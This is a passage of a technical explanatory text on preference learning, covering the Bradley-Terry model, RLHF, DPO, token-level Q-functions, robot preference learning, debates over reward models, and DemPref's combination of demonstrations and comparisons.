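P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ) ).

Two answers with the same cost each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its cost is 1 lower than the other's, and 95% of the time if its cost is 3 lower. These percentages come from the maximum entropy model of the taxi drivers, applied to a driver with only two routes.

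The choices reveal only differences in cost between answers to the same prompt. Lowering the cost of every answer to one prompt by 5 would not change anyone's preferences between those answers, so we can't learn from the choices whether a good poem written for one prompt is better than a good proof written for another.

The model also assumes that one cost function explains all the choices, which may be false when the choices come from many people. Suppose three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of costs can make all three majority preferences more likely than not. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for any method that pools the judgements of different people.

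### Two routes to a policy

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number, the cost with its sign reversed. They usually build it from the language model itself by replacing the last layer. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy π to minimise

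E( c(x, y) ) + β E( log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ).

The reference model π_ref is normally the language model before this stage. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores wrongly because they were absent from its training data.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the policy that solves the problem above:

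π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( −c(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the solution, use the formula to replace c in the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

β E( log( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ) ) − β log Z(x).

The expectation is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

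−c(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( β ρ₂ − β ρ₁ ) ),

where ρ is the log-ratio log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) of each answer. The cost has dropped out of the formula. A developer can train the policy by supervised learning to make people's choices likely, and β times the log-ratio then acts as an implied reward.

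Suppose β is 1 and the log-ratios of two answers are 0.4 and −0.6. The policy produces the first answer about 1.5 times as often as the reference model does, and the second about 0.55 times as often. The implied rewards differ by 1, so the implied probability that a person will prefer the first answer is 73%. DPO weights its update by the probability of the outcome that did not occur, which is 27% if the person prefers the first answer and 73% if the person prefers the second.

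Log-ratios of −1 and −2 would give the same 73%. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less likely than before, as long as it reduces the rejected answer's probability by a larger factor. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that developers should expect this, because the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, must fall below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Many developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so the probability of those answers falls on average. The policy moves the lost probability to answers that nobody compared, which can lead to overfitting.

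In the original tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to RLHF's 58% of the time.

### A language model as a Q-function

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model writes one token at a time. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues define the state as the text already written and the action as the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state.

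Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers to probabilities with an exponential formula. The entropy-regularised expert converts its Q-values to probabilities in the same way, using exp( ( V(s) − Q(s, a) ) / β ). A logit is thus a Q-value with its sign reversed, and every language model behaves optimally for some cost function, which training on preferences changes.

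The soft Bellman equation, with the charge for leaving the reference model included, gives the implied cost of a single token:

−β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = c(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is a shaped version of the true cost. When it is summed over a complete answer, the values of V cancel except for the one at the prompt. Both answers share that value, so the shaping does not change the predicted preferences.

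The log-ratios in the earlier example might break down over three tokens like this:

| | Opening token, shared | Next token | Last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second answer | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The person judged only the complete answers, but the reward implied by the policy drops mostly at one token. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a trained model by inserting two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implied reward fell at the false words and barely changed elsewhere. This is promising, but the evidence is a few inspected examples rather than a measured success rate.

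If logits are Q-values, searching for a likely answer is a form of planning. Keeping the five most likely partial answers at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more than five, the answers became very long and the win rate fell, probably because the search exploited errors in the implied reward.

### Robots, where the next state is harder to know

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) applies the same idea to robots. A person compares two short segments of behaviour, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the total cost of each. Like IQ-Learn, the method replaces each cost with Q(s, a) − γ E( V(s′) ), so it can fit a Q-function to the preferences without a reward network. DPO is the special case in which each task has only one step.

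With more steps, V has to describe the best policy for the implied costs. This policy changes whenever Q does, so the method alternates between fitting Q to the preferences and updating V. The Q-values can also drift without limit, because adding a constant to the cost of every step changes the Q-values but not the preferences. A penalty on large implied costs prevents this.

The table compares the method with a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, on four of the eight tasks with preferences from real people. Higher scores are better.

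| Task | Reward model first | Q-function directly | Q-function, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70.2 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 68.8 | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Lifting an object | 90.0 | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Moving a can | 53.6 | 57.6 | 13.8 |

Hejna and Sadigh count their method as equal or better on six of the eight tasks. Most of those are ties within the margin of error, and their method had a higher average on only two. But its results varied less between runs, and it needed one fewer network.

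The difference between a cost and a Q-value matters less for text than for robots. To get a robot's cost from its Q-value, the learner must estimate the average V of the possible next states, which depends on the mud, the motors and the rest of the dynamics. For a language model, the next state is the current text plus the chosen token, and the learner can compute V there from the model's logits. Adding a token to a text also always has the same result, so the dynamics can't change and make every Q-value wrong, as the closed road did on the farm. This advantage is smaller when a model calls software tools or holds a conversation, because the replies are uncertain.

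Even for text, only the conversion from Q-values to costs is easy. Converting costs to Q-values requires summing over every possible continuation of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token answers.

### Does the detour through a reward model gain anything?

By 2025, RLHF and similar methods had outperformed DPO in many studies, despite DPO's good results in its original paper. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. New answers sampled from the policy don't add information about those preferences either, since the same reward model labels them.

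Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting a policy directly, however much data there is. Suppose the reward model can express exactly those rewards that are log-probabilities of answers under some policy in the learner's class. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability under the best-fitting policy, and optimising that reward with an entropy bonus returns the same policy. If there is a reference model, the class must also contain the best policies.

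They then tested the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of open models. Both routes used the same human preferences, starting model and training algorithm, DPO. In the reward-model route, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model route won by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. The reward-model route could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained, without new human judgements.

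The paper considers five existing or possible explanations.

| Possible advantage of the reward-model route | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the policy are valuable in themselves | Their labels contain no new human judgements |
| It keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra answers make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the prompts barely helped |
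| Reward models make better use of varied data | The gain remained when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones |

Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training a reward model tends to produce a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches all policies. DPO's implied reward doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it is built from Q-values, which have to account for every way the text could continue. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze, where a few successful routes are enough to learn that reaching the exit is good and walking through walls is bad, but learning the policy directly requires evidence about the right turn in every cell.

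A reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one as large as the policy, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the gap should also disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one, and two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the reward-model route gained about one point at most. The second scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. A judge then has to know the person's summary and could simply write it down, and the reward-model route gained nothing.

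These tests are the best evidence for the explanation because they could have refuted it. GPT-4o supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries, but that alone can't explain why the gap is missing there, since the gap remained in another test that used GPT-4o's labels. But all the experiments concern summarisation with fairly small models, and nobody directly measured how simple the learned rules are.

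*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers a different explanation, which is that implied rewards depend too heavily on the particular tokens in an answer. Training on one answer changes the implied reward of another depending on the tokens in each, so it may not raise the reward of a good answer that uses different words.

Two papers examine when the two routes differ. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that they are equivalent only under an assumption that the usual derivation leaves unstated. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when people answer a fraction γ of comparisons at random, DPO's loss is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ² if the reward model is large enough. If 8% of answers are random, the losses are of the order of 0.08 for DPO and 0.006 for RLHF. The condition on size matters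 because Swamy and colleagues' theorem also covers noisy choices, so both routes would end with the same errors if they could express the same rewards.

A reward model also has to be good enough to improve the policy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained to judge its own answers but barely got better at it, and training on its judgements did not improve the policy. The same training made a 32-billion-parameter judge 10% more accurate. Larger judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on those answers but didn't improve the policy either. So even if judging is the simpler task, a small model may fail to learn it, and a judge may not be useful for answers unlike those it was trained on.

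When training models to reason, developers usually avoid this problem by using an answer checker instead of a reward model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

### Different feedback, one cost function

Preferences can be used to train a policy without an explicit cost function, or combined with other evidence to infer one. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with lower-cost options more likely. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have taken. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stay where it is rather than carry on. If the choices are independent given the costs, the observer multiplies their probabilities.

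In the example of the three roads, suppose a point of danger is worth either 3 or 5 minutes to the driver, and both values are equally likely at first. We measure costs in minutes, so an option's probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra minute of cost.

| What the driver does | Probability if a point is worth 3 minutes | Probability if it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes B when A, B and C are open | 84% | 73% |
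| Takes over from a car heading for A, and drives B | 88% | 99.8% |
| Prefers an 18-minute road with no danger to B | 27% | 73% |
| All three | 20% | 53% |

The observer should now assign a probability of 53 / (20 + 53), or 73%, to the value of 5 minutes. Most of the evidence comes from the comparison, because the other two choices make sense under both values. The demonstration would have been more useful at the start, when the observer could have used it to rule out drivers who ignore danger or always avoid it. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, a robot that could choose what to ask for did best with demonstrations at first and comparisons later.

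The method depends on knowing which options a person is aware of. If a driver has never heard of road B, the method will lead to the wrong conclusion about their preferences, as in the earlier example. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence of what they want. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have made a small correction probably thinks the correction would not have been enough.

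The same formula works if Q-values of actions replace the costs of whole trajectories, so the kind of feedback doesn't determine whether a system learns a cost or a Q-value. For example, demonstrations can train the taxi model's costs or IQ-Learn's Q-function, and preferences can train a reward model or DPO's policy.

### One demonstration, then questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations and preferences in a method called DemPref. The robot uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the weights in a person's cost function, then refines it by asking the person to compare trajectories. The paper proves that starting with demonstrations gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because the robot can use them to choose better questions. In simulation, the order made a small but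 consistent difference.

With simulated users, one demonstration and 10 questions gave weights as accurate as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped with driving and landing but slowed learning with the arm, though three were still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the poorer quality of the arm demonstrations, which made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

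The choice of questions matters too. An earlier method looked for questions whose answers the robot could not predict. Two identical trajectories meet this requirement perfectly, and the answer reveals nothing. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is hardly better. DemPref can instead choose the question with the largest value of

(robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty about the answer).

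For identical trajectories, the two terms are equal and the value is zero. In tests, people found the questions chosen by this rule easier to answer. The robot stops asking when the expected information from the best remaining question is worth less than the effort of answering it.

In one study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person tried inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and DemPref, which still used the earlier rule, with one demonstration and 15 questions. People found the arm hard to steer. The costs learned from demonstrations alone often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the arm didn't try to reach the goal when the obstacle stood closer to the robot in the test. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and preferred to use DemPref in future. They did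 not find it significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.
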